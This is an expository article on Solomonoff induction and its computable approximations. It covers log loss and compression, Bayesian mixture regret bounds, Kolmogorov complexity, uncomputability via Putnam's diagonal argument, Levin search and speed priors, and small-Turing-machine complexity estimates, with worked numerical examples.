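# Computable approximations to Solomonoff induction, and neural networks as approximators

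## What does Solomonoff induction do, and what does it guarantee?

Solomonoff induction is a mathematical method for predicting how a sequence of symbols will continue. It averages what every computer program that could have produced the symbols so far would output next, giving shorter programs more weight. Ray Solomonoff published it in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I* (1964). Philosophers since David Hume have asked what justifies drawing conclusions about the future from past observations, and part of Solomonoff's aim was to find a formal rule for doing so.

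Solomonoff induction has unusually strong guarantees. If some computer program could generate the data, even one that uses random numbers, the method's predictions approach the best possible ones, and its total error stays below a limit that depends on the length of that program. No computer can carry out the method exactly. Solomonoff later described it as a kind of "gold standard", and researchers have since built many computable substitutes, from file compressors to neural networks.

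### Prediction and compression

A predictor is a rule that takes the symbols so far in a sequence and gives a probability for each possible next symbol. It can be applied to weather records and share prices, which are already sequences. Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, also treats classification as sequence prediction, by writing each example next to its label, one pair after another, and predicting the label missing at the end.

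The standard way to score a predictor is log loss, which is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability the predictor gave to the symbol that came next. If that probability was 1/2, the loss is 1 bit. At 1/4 it is 2 bits, at 1 it is zero, and at 0 it is infinite. Logarithms turn products into sums, so the total log loss over a sequence equals minus the logarithm of the probability the predictor gave to the whole sequence. The regret of one predictor relative to another is its extra total log loss on the same sequence.

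Log loss also corresponds to the size of a compressed file. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, explain the connection through arithmetic coding, a compression technique from the 1970s. The encoder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it into pieces, one for each possible first symbol, each as wide as that symbol's probability. It keeps the piece for the actual first symbol, divides that piece according to the predictor's probabilities for the second symbol, and repeats this until the message ends. Their example encodes the word AIXI. A has probability 0.45, which leaves the interval from 0 to 0.45. I then has probability 0.6, which leaves 0.09 to 0.36. After the remaining two letters, the encoder writes enough binary digits to identify the final interval, which gives 0101010 for the whole word.

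The width of the final interval is the probability P of the whole message, and it takes about −log₂ P bits to single out an interval of that width. A decoder recovers the message by running the same predictor, making the same cuts and checking which piece the number falls in. The real file is slightly longer than the total log loss, but *Lossless Compression* (2025), a paper on testing time-series models, puts the excess at typically under 2 bits per sequence. That is small enough to ignore, so the benchmark *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) scores language models by the theoretical code length of a text as a percentage of its original size, without running an encoder. This score leaves out the bits needed to store the model, which matters a good deal in any comparison with Solomonoff's method.

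Any compressor can also be used to predict the next symbol. One can append each candidate symbol to the data, compress the result, and measure how much the compressed file grows. Each extra bit halves the symbol's probability.

### Averaging over several predictors

A Bayesian mixture combines several predictors when it is not known in advance which one suits the data. Each predictor starts with a prior weight, and the weights add up to at most 1. The mixture's forecast for each symbol is the weighted average of the predictors' forecasts. After each symbol, the mixture multiplies each predictor's weight by the probability that predictor gave to the symbol, then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1.

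Suppose a sequence of bits comes from one of three sources: one that prints only zeros (prior weight 1/4), one that alternates 0101… (1/4), or a fair coin (1/2). The observed bits are 0000.

| Bits so far | Weight of "all zeros" | Weight of "alternating" | Weight of "fair coin" | Probability that the next bit is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
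| 00 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 5/6 |
| 000 | 4/5 | 0 | 1/5 | 9/10 |
| 0000 | 8/9 | 0 | 1/9 | 17/18, about 0.94 |

The second zero rules out the alternating source. Each further zero halves the coin's weight relative to "all zeros", because a zero has probability 1/2 under the coin and 1 under "all zeros".

How much does it cost to hedge in this way? Write ξ(x) for the probability that the mixture gives to a whole sequence x, μᵢ(x) for the probability that member i gives to it, and wᵢ for that member's prior weight. The mixture's probability is a sum of terms wᵢμᵢ(x), none of them negative, so it is at least as large as any single term:

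ξ(x) ≥ wᵢ μᵢ(x)

−log₂ ξ(x) ≤ −log₂ μᵢ(x) + log₂(1/wᵢ)

The second line is the first with logarithms taken and signs reversed. It means the mixture's regret relative to member i is at most log₂(1/wᵢ) bits. A member with prior weight 1/4 can beat the mixture by at most 2 bits in total, and one with a weight of one in a million by at most about 20. Sterkenburg (2026) stresses in *Solomonoff Induction* that the bound holds on every sequence, whatever its source.

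The example shows this. On 0000 the mixture's total log loss is 1.83 bits, compared with zero for the "all zeros" predictor, and if the zeros continue forever the total approaches 2 bits without reaching it. If the fifth symbol is a 1 instead, the mixture loses about 4.2 bits on that symbol, which brings its total to 6 bits, compared with 5 for the coin. The regret relative to the coin is therefore 1 bit, which is exactly log₂ 2.

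### Every program as a hypothesis

A mixture's predictions are limited by its members. Given 001001001…, only the fair coin remains in the three-member mixture after the third symbol, so the mixture assigns probability 1/2 to every later symbol. Adding a fourth member that repeats 001 would fix only this case. Solomonoff's solution was to include every pattern that a computer can produce.

That requires a universal machine, a computer that can run any program if it has enough time and memory. Every general-purpose programming language in effect defines one. Once one such machine is chosen as the reference, the length of programs on it can be measured in bits. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object, K, is the length of the shortest program that produces it. A million zeros have low complexity, since a short loop prints them. A million tosses of a fair coin almost certainly have no description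 much shorter than the list of tosses. The measure is named after the Soviet mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov, who reached the idea independently in 1965 while working on the nature of randomness and acknowledged Solomonoff's priority when he learned of the earlier work.

Each computable source ν gets a prior weight of 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is its complexity, so each additional bit of program halves the weight. The weights add up to at most 1, as a prior's must, provided that no valid program is the beginning of another. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) presents this prior as a compromise between two old maxims. It follows Epicurus's advice to keep every explanation that fits the facts by giving every computable source some weight, and William of Ockham's preference for the simplest explanation by giving simple sources the most.

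A second construction reaches nearly the same mixture without mentioning weights at all. Take a reference machine that reads its program from left to right and writes its output from left to right, never erasing anything. Feed it coin flips in place of a program. The universal prior M(x) is the probability that the output begins with x. Coin flips reproduce a particular program of ℓ bits with probability 2^(−ℓ), which gives

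M(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p),

where the sum runs over all programs p whose output starts with x, each cut off at the bit where x is complete. To predict, divide: the probability of symbol a after x is M(xa)/M(x). Programs that have already printed something different from x drop out of the sum, and among the survivors a program ten bits longer than another counts about a thousandth as much.

M can model random data even though every program in this sum is deterministic, because the programs can take random input. One short program copies the rest of its input to its output. When that input is fair coin flips, the output is too. The mixture therefore includes the fair coin, with a weight set by the length of the copying instruction. Other programs turn the flips into biased coin flips or noisy weather data. Rathmanner and Hutter report that the sum over programs and the explicit mixture over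 random sources agree up to a constant factor.

Some programs print x and then stop, or run forever without printing anything more. They contribute to M(x) but to neither M(x0) nor M(x1). If M(x) is 0.010, the two continuations might have 0.006 and 0.003, with the remaining 0.001 belonging to programs that print nothing after x. A function that can lose probability in this way is called a semimeasure. Leonid Levin built the rigorous version of the theory around semimeasures in about 1970 because no program can list exactly the computable probability distributions. A program can list a slightly larger class that also includes semimeasures, and the mixture over that class is itself a member of it. Rescaling at each step gives ordinary probabilities, here 2/3 and 1/3. Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, use the rescaled version because neural networks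 output probabilities that add up to 1.

### The convergence theorem

Solomonoff's 1964 abstract admits that it contains "few rigorous results". The main one came 14 years later, in 1978, again from Solomonoff. Let μ be the true source, which may be random but whose probabilities some program can compute, and let K(μ) be the length of the shortest such program. At each step, take the difference between M's probability and μ's probability for each possible next symbol, square it, and add up over the symbols. Average over the sequences that μ might produce, which is what E stands for below, and sum over all time steps t without end. Then

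Σₜ E[ Σₐ (M(a | past) − μ(a | past))² ] ≤ K(μ) ln 2,

apart from an additive constant that depends on the reference machine. (Some authors give half this figure. Vitányi and Li, in *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity*, count the error on only one of the two symbols of a binary alphabet.)

The theorem follows from the regret bound. Since μ has weight 2^(−K(μ)) in the mixture, M's regret relative to μ is at most K(μ) bits. The factor ln 2 converts bits to nats, and the expected extra log loss at each step, measured in nats, is at least the squared error.

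The left side is an infinite sum and the right side is a fixed number, so the errors shrink towards zero with probability 1. If μ takes a program of 1,000 bits, the expected total squared error is at most about 693. In a binary sequence, an error of 0.1 in the probability of a 1 means an equal error in the probability of a 0, so together they add 0.02 to the total. On average, M can therefore be off by 0.1 or more at most about 35,000 times, however long the sequence is.

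The result is even simpler for a source with no randomness. If a program of N bits prints the sequence, M's total log loss on it is at most N bits. Whenever M's most probable symbol is wrong, M gave the right one a probability of at most 1/2 and so incurred a loss of at least 1 bit. M's best guess can therefore be wrong at most N times. Grau-Moya and colleagues say informally that after fewer than N errors the method will predict the future "perfectly". That is a fair description of M's best guesses, but the probability M gives the right symbol only approaches 1, and we can't tell from the predictions whether M has made its last error.

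Pierre-Simon Laplace's older rule of succession treats the data as tosses of a coin whose bias is equally likely to have any value. After n ones in a row, it gives another one probability (n+1)/(n+2). Its total log loss on a run of n ones is log₂(n+1) bits, which is about 20 after a million ones and grows without limit. By contrast, M's total loss on the same run never exceeds the length of a program that prints ones forever. Hutter also shows that no computable prior of low complexity can improve on the universal one by more than an additive constant, and that for most sources a number of errors proportional to K(μ) is unavoidable.

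The theorem bounds the total error but not when the errors occur. If a source prints a million zeros and then switches to the digits of π, the bound still holds because K(μ) covers the program for both parts, but most of the errors come after the switch, when a user might have begun to trust the predictions. The known guarantees for the next symbol alone are weak and a little strange. After n ones, M gives a zero a probability of roughly 2^(−K(n)), which is higher when n has a short description. A zero is therefore more probable under M after exactly 1,000,000 ones than after 982,093.

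The bound on total errors can also be far too pessimistic. Rathmanner and Hutter describe a source that repeatedly shows the same complicated image, which takes about a million bits to describe. The theorem allows about a million errors, even though nearly all the difficulty is in predicting the first showing. *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* (Chernov, Hutter and Schmidhuber, 2007) gives a later bound that replaces K(μ) with the complexity of the source given what the predictor has already seen, plus a small term for the position in the sequence. After one image, that complexity is close to zero because a short program can repeat the image. If the future does not resemble the past, the new bound is hardly better than the old one.

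The remaining assumption is that μ is computable. Hutter regards it as mild, because a physical process that no computer could simulate would overturn a central thesis of computer science. Sterkenburg finds the assumption hard to evaluate. Much of the theory holds without it, since the regret bound does not require a true source. On any sequence, M's total log loss is at most that of any computable predictor plus the length in bits of that predictor's program. This applies to any trained neural network, although the program must then include the network's weights, which may take up billions of bits.

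### Changing the reference machine

All these quantities depend on the reference machine, and nothing in the theory picks one out. The invariance theorem limits the damage. Any universal machine can run programs written for any other if it first reads an interpreter, a program that translates between them. So if the shortest program for x on machine V has k bits, machine U can print x with k bits plus the length of its interpreter for V. The same works in reverse, and therefore

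|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c,

where c depends on the two machines and is the same for every x. The two versions of M likewise stay within a constant factor of each other, so neither can beat the other by more than a fixed number of bits on any sequence.

How much the choice of machine matters depends on the amount of data. If the interpreter takes 100,000 bits in either direction, then on a file of ten megabytes, or 80 million bits, the choice changes the total log loss by at most 0.125% of the file's size. For a sequence of a hundred bits, the theorem gives no useful information, and Hutter concedes that predictions for sequences shorter than a typical interpreter "can be arbitrary". Sterkenburg points out that if the sequence is fixed first and the machines are chosen afterwards, the difference between the two complexities can be arbitrarily large. With unlimited data from a computable source,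 the predictions of both versions converge to the true probabilities, and therefore to each other, with probability 1. But for any two versions, there are some sequences on which their predictions never converge. Researchers still dispute how much this dependence on the machine undermines the theory's claim to objectivity.

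## Why can no computer carry it out?

M is defined as a sum over the programs that print the data, but no general method can tell which programs will ever do so. This is a form of the halting problem, and it rules out calculating M directly from the sum. No other method would work either, because M can learn every computable sequence, and the philosopher Hilary Putnam showed in 1963 that no computable predictor can.

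### The halting problem

M(x) is the total weight of the programs whose output starts with x. A computer can approximate it by running all programs in parallel: one step of program 1, then one step each of programs 1 and 2, then of 1, 2 and 3, and so on. Every program eventually gets as many steps as it needs, whereas if the computer ran them one after another, the first one that runs forever would block the rest. Each time a program of ℓ bits finishes printing x, the computer adds 2^(−ℓ) to a running total, which never falls and converges to M(x). *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) uses this procedure to show that M can be approached from below.

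The difficulty is knowing how much weight is still to come. A program that has not printed x after a billion steps may print it on the next step or never, and Alan Turing's 1936 work implies that no program can determine in every case whether another will print x. *Algorithmic Probability* (Solomonoff, 2009) gives a short loop as an example. While a number is greater than 4, the loop halves it if it is even, and otherwise triples it and adds 1. Starting from 7, the loop stops after 14 steps, but starting from 27, it takes more than 100 steps and passes 9,000 on the way. At the time, the loop was known to stop for every starting number up to more than sixty million, but nobody had proved that it would stop for all of them.

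The other strings of the same length give an upper bound on M(x), but the bound never reaches M(x). The values of M for all strings of one length add up to at most 1, so weight assigned to one string is unavailable to the others. Suppose the running totals are 0.45 for the string 0 and 0.40 for the string 1. Then M(0) lies between 0.45 and 0.60. If M were an ordinary probability distribution, the unassigned 0.15 would shrink to zero as the computation continued, and the two bounds would meet. But M loses some weight to programs that never print anything, so part of the 0.15 will stay unassigned forever, and the computer can't determine how much. For long strings, the upper bound is useless in practice. M(x) may be 2^(−100) for a string of a thousand bits while the unassigned weight is still above a tenth.

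Kolmogorov complexity has the same problem, except that its estimates approach the true value from above. A search through all programs can lower its estimate of K(x) whenever it finds a shorter program that prints x. But as *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes, the search can't in general prove that no shorter one exists, since some of the shorter candidates may still be running.

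### Putnam's diagonal argument

Putnam was criticising Rudolf Carnap, a philosopher who wanted formal rules for how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis. Putnam required that such rules eventually detect any computable pattern and that a computer be able to apply them. Sterkenburg, in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*, gives a short version of the proof that no method can meet both requirements.

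Take any computable predictor p for sequences of bits, and build a sequence as follows:

1. Run p on the bits written so far.
2. Write the bit to which p gives the lower probability, or 0 if the two are equal.
3. Go back to step 1.

Predictor p gave each bit of this sequence a probability of at most 1/2, so its total log loss after t bits is at least t, which is no better than guessing by coin toss. The sequence is computable, because a program made of p and the three instructions above prints it. M's total loss on the sequence is therefore at most the length of that program, while p's loss grows without limit. So p is not M and cannot match M's guarantee, and the same holds for every other computable predictor.

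The table shows the procedure applied to Laplace's rule of succession, under which the next bit is 1 with probability (number of ones so far + 1)/(number of bits so far + 2).

| Bits so far | Probability of a 1 | Bit written | Probability that bit had |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 01 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 010 | 2/5 | 1 | 2/5 |
| 0101 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 01010 | 3/7 | 1 | 3/7 |

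Laplace's rule loses 7.1 bits on these six symbols, while a coin loses 6. It fails on simple alternation because it counts ones and zeros but ignores their order. A predictor that keeps separate counts for what follows a 0 and what follows a 1 would soon learn to predict the alternation. Applied to this predictor, the same procedure produces 001001100110…, which repeats 0011 after the first three bits, and the predictor never beats a coin on it. Averaging the two predictors gives another computable predictor, which fails on another sequence.

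Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, shows that random choices inside the predictor don't help, since the procedure can estimate their probabilities by simulation and write the less likely bit. Legg also shows that a sequence that defeats a predictor can be printed by a program only a fixed number of bits longer than that predictor, so a predictor able to learn every sequence of complexity up to n must have a complexity of at least about n.

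Such predictors exist. Legg constructs one with a built-in number h, the number of programs of at most n bits that go on printing forever. The predictor runs all programs of at most n bits in parallel until h of them have printed one symbol more than the data, and predicts with one that matches the data so far. Given enough data, only the h endless programs print that many symbols, and the predictions become correct. Writing down h takes about n bits, and no program can compute it from n. If one could, a short predictor could learn sequences of any complexity.

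Putnam thought that the argument does not apply to ordinary science, because scientists use the first proposed hypothesis that still fits the data and will settle on the true one if somebody proposes it. Sterkenburg answers that the difficulty then lies in proposing the hypotheses. No program can list every computable hypothesis without also listing some that hang, so a program that lists only hypotheses that never hang would miss some computable hypothesis that could be true. If the proposals may come from an uncomputable source, Carnap's rules could use that source too.

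### From M to its predictions

Leonid Levin's semimeasures, introduced above for technical convenience, also seem to avoid Putnam's argument. The idea comes from computability theory. Suppose a program could list every computable function that gives an answer for every whole number: f₁, f₂, f₃ and so on. Then g(n) = fₙ(n) + 1 would also be computable, but it would differ from every function on the list, so no program can produce such a list. The contradiction disappears if the list may include functions that give no answer for some inputs, because fₙ(n) and g(n) can both be undefined.

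Levin did the same with probabilities by admitting semimeasures, and Putnam's procedure cannot choose the next bit when applied to M, because it must first determine which continuation M makes less probable. It can compute only a rising total for each of the two continuations, and the smaller total may still overtake the larger.

But a predictor has to output the ratio M(xb)/M(x), where b is the next bit, and a ratio of two rising numbers can rise or fall. In the earlier example, M(x) is 0.010 and M(x0) is 0.006, so the true probability of a 0 is 0.6. At some point the running totals might be 0.004 and 0.003, which gives an estimate of 0.75. Later they might be 0.008 and 0.003, which gives 0.375.

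That is only one way to approximate the ratio, but Leike and Hutter proved that no procedure can approach M's predictions steadily from below. Sterkenburg found a shorter proof, which goes back to Putnam's original construction. Suppose such a procedure exists. We can use it to estimate, in parallel, the probability of another 1 after one 1, after two, after three and so on. An endless run of ones is computable, so M's probability of another 1 approaches 1 as the run grows, and for some length the rising estimate will pass 1/2. We write that many ones and then a 0. We then search for a further run of ones after which the estimate passes 1/2 again, write it, add another 0, and continue forever. The result is a computable sequence with infinitely many zeros, each of which had a probability below 1/2 under M. Each of these zeros adds more than 1 bit to M's total loss, so the loss is infinite,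 but M's total loss on a computable sequence has to be finite.

M's predictions are therefore only limit-computable. A program can produce a sequence of estimates that converges to the right value, but a later estimate may be worse than an earlier one.

If M is rescaled so that its probabilities add up to 1, no program can compute it or even approach it from below. Leike (2016) explains why in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*. If a program could approach the rescaled M from below, subtracting its estimates for all other strings of the same length from 1 would give an upper bound that converges to a string's true probability. The rescaled M would then be computable, which Putnam's argument rules out. Dropping every program that eventually stops printing is worse still, because it requires knowing which programs print forever, and for some reference machines the result is not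 even limit-computable.

| Quantity | Can a program approach it steadily from below? | Can a program's estimates converge to it? |
|---|---|---|
| M(x) | Yes | Yes |
| M's prediction for the next symbol | No | Yes |
| Rescaled M and its predictions | No | Yes |
| M without programs that stop printing | No | Not for every reference machine |

Sterkenburg shows that allowing limit-computable methods does not give us a best method either. An imaginary machine that could solve the halting problem for ordinary programs could calculate M's predictions exactly, then run Putnam's procedure on them to print a sequence on which M never predicts better than a coin flip. The same problem arises with still more powerful imaginary machines.

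### Uncomputable does not mean slow

Popular accounts often say that Solomonoff induction would need an enormous or infinite amount of computing power. This runs together several different difficulties.

A problem is intractable if a program could solve it but would take far too long. Averaging over every program of up to 100 bits, with a limit of a million steps each, is an example. There are about 2.5 × 10³⁰ such programs, so a computer that performs 10¹⁸ steps a second would need about 80 billion years. Faster hardware or a better algorithm would shorten the calculation, and we know in advance when it will end.

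A quantity is uncomputable if no single program can calculate it, for every input, to whatever precision the user chooses, and more hardware does not change that. Particular values may still be easy to estimate. For example, M's probability for another 1 after a million 1s is close to 1.

M's predictions are uncomputable, but a program can still approximate them. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) defines limit-computable functions as those that a program can approximate to "arbitrary but unknown precision". The estimates converge to the true values as compute grows, but however large the computer, we can't know that they have reached a given precision. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) mean the same kind of limit in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* when they call Solomonoff induction an optimum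 "in the limit of infinite compute".

### The missing error bound

Putnam's argument also shows that no program can estimate M's predictions and compute a bound on the error that shrinks to zero. Suppose one could. For each bit of a sequence, we could wait until the bound fell below 0.01 and then write the bit with the lower estimated probability. M would give each bit of this sequence a probability of at most 0.51, so it would lose at least 0.97 bits on each one. But the sequence would be computable, so M's total loss on it would have to be finite, which is again a contradiction.

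Leike and Hutter compare a limit-computable function to an "anytime algorithm", which a user can interrupt whenever an answer is needed. The user needs a rule for when to interrupt it. The rule might be to run each program for ten seconds, or to wait until the estimate has stayed the same for an hour. Any rule that a computer can follow turns the approximation into a computable predictor, and Putnam's procedure then produces a sequence on which it fails. Sterkenburg points out that if no computer can follow the rule, no computer can produce the predictions either.

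So a user who stops at a finite time loses the guarantee that the predictions will become right for every computable source. But if the user fixes a set of computable predictors in advance and averages over them, the regret bound for Bayesian mixtures still holds relative to each predictor in the set. The set can be very large, but it always leaves out some computable predictor. Neth stresses in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) that no computable approximation behaves like M in the long run.

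Solomonoff thought the incomputability of M was harmless, and even an advantage. Every computable method permanently misses some patterns, whereas a search that keeps approximating M will find any given pattern if it runs long enough. In his view, users need to know how well their current model will predict new data, but rarely how far it is from M. They can estimate its predictive accuracy by testing it on data held back from the search. They can also compare any two models by adding each model's program length to its log loss on the data, and keep the one with the smaller total.

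Testing on held-back data is a good way to choose between models already found, but it doesn't show how much better a model could be. A test might show that a predictor has a loss of 0.9 bits per symbol. That loss could be due to unpredictable noise, or to a pattern produced by a short program that the search missed because the program needed eleven seconds and the search allowed ten.

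## What changes when programs are charged for their running time?

In 1973 Levin proposed adding the logarithm of a program's running time to its length, which penalizes slow programs gradually instead of setting a fixed time limit. A prior built on this penalty is computable, because a computer can work out how much weight unfinished programs could still add. The prior predicts almost as well as M on any source that a reasonably fast program can compute, but calculating it is far too slow to be practical.

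### Kt complexity and Levin search

Levin's measure, Kt, is the lowest combined score that any program for x achieves:

Kt(x) = min over p of [ℓ(p) + log₂ t(p, x)],

where ℓ(p) is the length of program p in bits and t(p, x) is the number of steps it takes to print x. (Levin (1984), in *Randomness Conservation Inequalities; Information and Independence in Mathematical Theories*, uses natural logarithms, which changes only the units.) One more bit of program costs as much as a doubling of the running time. A 100-bit program that runs for a million steps scores about 120, so a 110-bit program that does the same job in 30 steps beats it with a score of about 115.

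Unlike Kolmogorov complexity, Kt is computable. A program that contains x and copies it out is only slightly longer than x and finishes quickly, so its score is an upper limit for Kt(x). A program can't do better if its length alone exceeds this limit or if it has already run for too many steps, so computing Kt(x) takes only a finite search.

The logarithm comes from Levin search, a method for solving problems whose answers are hard to find but easy to check, such as factoring a large number. The search runs all programs in parallel and gives a program of ℓ bits a fraction 2^(−ℓ) of the time. If the program needs t steps, it finishes when the search has used about 2^ℓ × t steps in total, and the logarithm of that number is ℓ + log₂ t.

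An ordinary computer can do this in phases. In phase i, it runs each program of length ℓ ≤ i bits from the beginning for 2^(i−ℓ) steps. Suppose there are three programs: A is 0, B is 10 and C is 110. A runs forever, B prints the answer after 12 steps, and C prints it after 3.

| Phase | Steps for A | Steps for B | Steps for C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | – | – | |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | – | |
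| 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 | |
| 4 | 8 | 4 | 2 | |
| 5 | 16 | 8 | 4 | C prints the answer |
| 6 | 32 | 16 | 8 | B would have printed it |

Although C is longer than B, it wins because its score is lower. C scores 3 + log₂ 3, or about 4.6, and B scores 2 + log₂ 12, or about 5.6. The search takes 52 steps to find the output that C prints in 3 steps.

Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, gives a general bound on Levin search, which takes at most 2^ℓ times as long as any given ℓ-bit program needs to find and check the answer. This multiplier doesn't depend on the size of the numbers being factored, so theorists count Levin search as being as fast as the best program. For a 100-bit program, however, the multiplier is about 10³⁰. Hutter's algorithm reduces it to 5 for programs with a proof that they are correct and fast, but it must first search through possible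 proofs, which takes time exponential in the length of the proof.

Searches of this kind have worked on small problems. Hutter's survey *Algorithmic Information Theory* credits Jürgen Schmidhuber with the first practical versions, which used a carefully chosen programming language and reused subroutines from easier problems. Schmidhuber's *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* describes an early application in which the search found neural network weights for several toy problems from a few training examples.

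### Two speed priors

Schmidhuber turned the search into a prior by letting the phases go on forever. This version, called FAST, has no answer to look for and simply records what every program prints. Schmidhuber (2002), in *The Speed Prior*, gives phase i a weight of 2^(−i), because each phase takes roughly twice as long as the one before:

S_Fast(x) = Σᵢ 2^(−i) Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)),

where the second sum runs over the programs whose output begins with x within phase i. As a result, all the strings that take more than t steps to compute share a total probability of at most about 1/t.

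One can also sample from this prior with a coin. Toss it until the first head, on toss i, and allow 2^i steps. Then run a program whose bits are further coin tosses, halving the remaining allowance each time the program reads another bit. (Researchers have since used random programs with a time limit to make training data for neural networks.)

Filan, Leike and Hutter (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, proposed a variant that applies Levin's penalty directly:

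S_Kt(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)) / t(p, x),

where the sum runs over all programs that print x. They also showed that S_Fast is the same sum with 2^(−2ℓ(p)) in place of 2^(−ℓ(p)), up to a constant factor. Length counts twice in S_Fast because a longer program gets less time in each phase, and then also gets less weight when it finishes. The two programs from the search above show the difference:

| Program | Length | Steps | Weight in M | Weight in S_Kt | Weight in S_Fast |
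|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 2 bits | 12 | 1/4 | 1/48 | 1/128 |
| C | 3 bits | 3 | 1/8 | 1/24 | 1/128 |

M favours B by two to one, S_Kt favours C by two to one, and S_Fast weights them equally.

### How well they predict

The main theorem of Filan and colleagues covers every source μ that is "estimable in polynomial time". This means that some program can calculate μ's probability for any string of n symbols, up to a constant factor, in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of n. At each step a predictor names the next symbol and incurs a loss between 0 and 1. Let L_μ be the expected total loss over n symbols of a predictor that knows μ, and L_S that of a predictor that uses S_Kt. Then

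L_S − L_μ ≤ 2Dₙ + 2√(L_μ Dₙ), with Dₙ = O(log n).

Here Dₙ is the expected regret of S_Kt relative to μ, in nats, and O(log n) means that this regret grows no faster than a constant times log n. The same inequality holds for M, but M's regret never exceeds a constant, roughly K(μ) ln 2.

Suppose a source has no randomness, and a program of ℓ bits prints its first n symbols in n³ steps. That program alone contributes 2^(−ℓ)/n³ to S_Kt, so the total log loss of S_Kt is at most ℓ + 3 log₂ n bits. For a 1,000-bit program, this limit is 1,060 bits after a million symbols and 1,120 after a trillion, while M's limit stays at 1,000. As with M, the number of wrong best guesses has the same limit.

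S_Fast also makes only logarithmically many errors on such sequences. But nobody has proved a useful bound for random sources, because S_Fast penalizes a program's length twice. The fair coin's program copies its output from its input, and the copied bits count towards its length. After n tosses its weight is about 2^(−n) in M, which is the right probability, but about 2^(−2n) in S_Fast. The proof then gives a bound that grows in proportion to n, which is too weak to be useful. Filan and colleagues suspect that no useful bound holds for S_Fast.

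### How long they take to compute

M is not computable because no program can determine how much weight is still to come. For S_Fast, all the phases after phase k together add at most 2^(−k), so a computer can stop once this bound is a small enough fraction of the total so far.

The first k phases take 2^(k+1)(k−1) + 2 steps, and a string of n bits with no pattern needs about 2n phases. The time therefore grows exponentially with n, and for 100 bits it exceeds 10⁶² steps.

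S_Kt takes much longer to compute. Filan and colleagues can show only that the remainder after k phases is at most 2/(k+1), because a very large number of long programs might each finish almost as soon as they have been read. The number of phases needed therefore grows exponentially with n, and the running time grows doubly exponentially. An average string of ten bits needs at least 2,000 phases, or more than 10⁶⁰⁰ steps.

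A better algorithm might reduce these times, but neither prior can be approximated in polynomial time. The proof uses Putnam's procedure again. If a polynomial-time approximation existed, always writing the bit to which it assigns lower probability would produce a sequence computable in polynomial time. The approximation would be wrong at every step, but by the theorems, it can make only logarithmically many errors on such a sequence.

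S_Fast and S_Kt take less time when the data come from a fast program. If the sequence is computable in polynomial time, S_Fast takes polynomial time and S_Kt takes exponential time. S_Fast is still impractical because its time bound contains a factor of 2^(2ℓ), which is about 10³⁰ for a 50-bit program. Limiting program length and running time in advance doesn't avoid the problem either. Hutter's theoretical agent AIXItl considers only programs of at most l bits that run for at most t steps, and it still needs on the order of t × 2^l steps.

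### What a speed prior gives up

Being slower by a constant factor puts a program at little disadvantage. A program that takes a trillion steps per symbol is penalized only 40 bits more than one that takes a single step. The penalty depends mainly on how fast the running time grows. If a 100-bit program's running time quadruples with each additional symbol, its weight in S_Kt falls by a factor of four per symbol, while the fair coin's falls by a factor of about two, so the coin soon outweighs it. Unless some faster program also captures the pattern, S_Kt eventually predicts the sequence as if it were noise. M's total loss on the same sequence would be at most 100 bits.

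Applying Putnam's procedure to an algorithm that approximates S_Kt to within 1% produces a sequence whose program is short but extremely slow, and no faster program can help. S_Kt loses at least 0.98 bits on every symbol of this sequence, while M's total loss never exceeds the length of the program.

No real computer could print more than the first few bits of that sequence. For data that a real computer could produce, the penalty is modest, since even a program that ran for 10⁵⁰ steps would be penalized only 166 bits. S_Kt therefore loses very little accuracy on such data compared with M, but calculating it takes too much computation to be practical.

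### Counting the outputs of small machines

A different approach is to run every program up to some small size and count the results. It relies on Levin's coding theorem. Let m(x) be the probability that a random program prints exactly x and then stops. The theorem states that

K(x) = −log₂ m(x) + O(1),

so a string that random programs print often must also have a short program. The coding theorem method estimates m(x) by running large numbers of small Turing machines, which are simple abstract computers that read and write symbols on a tape. The share of the halting machines that leave x on the tape serves as the estimate.

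In *Calculating Kolmogorov Complexity from the Output Frequency Distributions of Small Turing Machines*, Soler-Toscano, Zenil and colleagues (2012) covered all 22¹⁰ (about 27 trillion) machines with two symbols and five internal states, using symmetries to avoid running most of them. The calculation took 18 days on 25 processors. It produced 99,608 different strings, including every string of up to 11 bits and all but two of the 12-bit strings. Among seven-bit strings, 0000000 and 1111111 were the most frequent, and 0001011 and its mirror images were the least frequent. There are about 3,600 times as many machines with six states, and the same calculation for them would take well over a century on the same hardware. Sakabe, Abrahão and colleagues (2026) note in *Tighter Bounds for Algorithmic Complexity Estimation* that researchers can only sample these machines.

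The halting problem is manageable at this size. A four-state machine that has not stopped after 107 steps never will. The limit for five-state machines, which an online collaboration proved in 2024 to be 47,176,870 steps, was unknown in 2012, so the team stopped every machine after 500. In a sample of 12 billion machines, 50 halted between step 500 and step 5,000. Missing these machines makes no difference for common strings, but it could matter for the rarest, whose estimated probabilities are around one in a billion.

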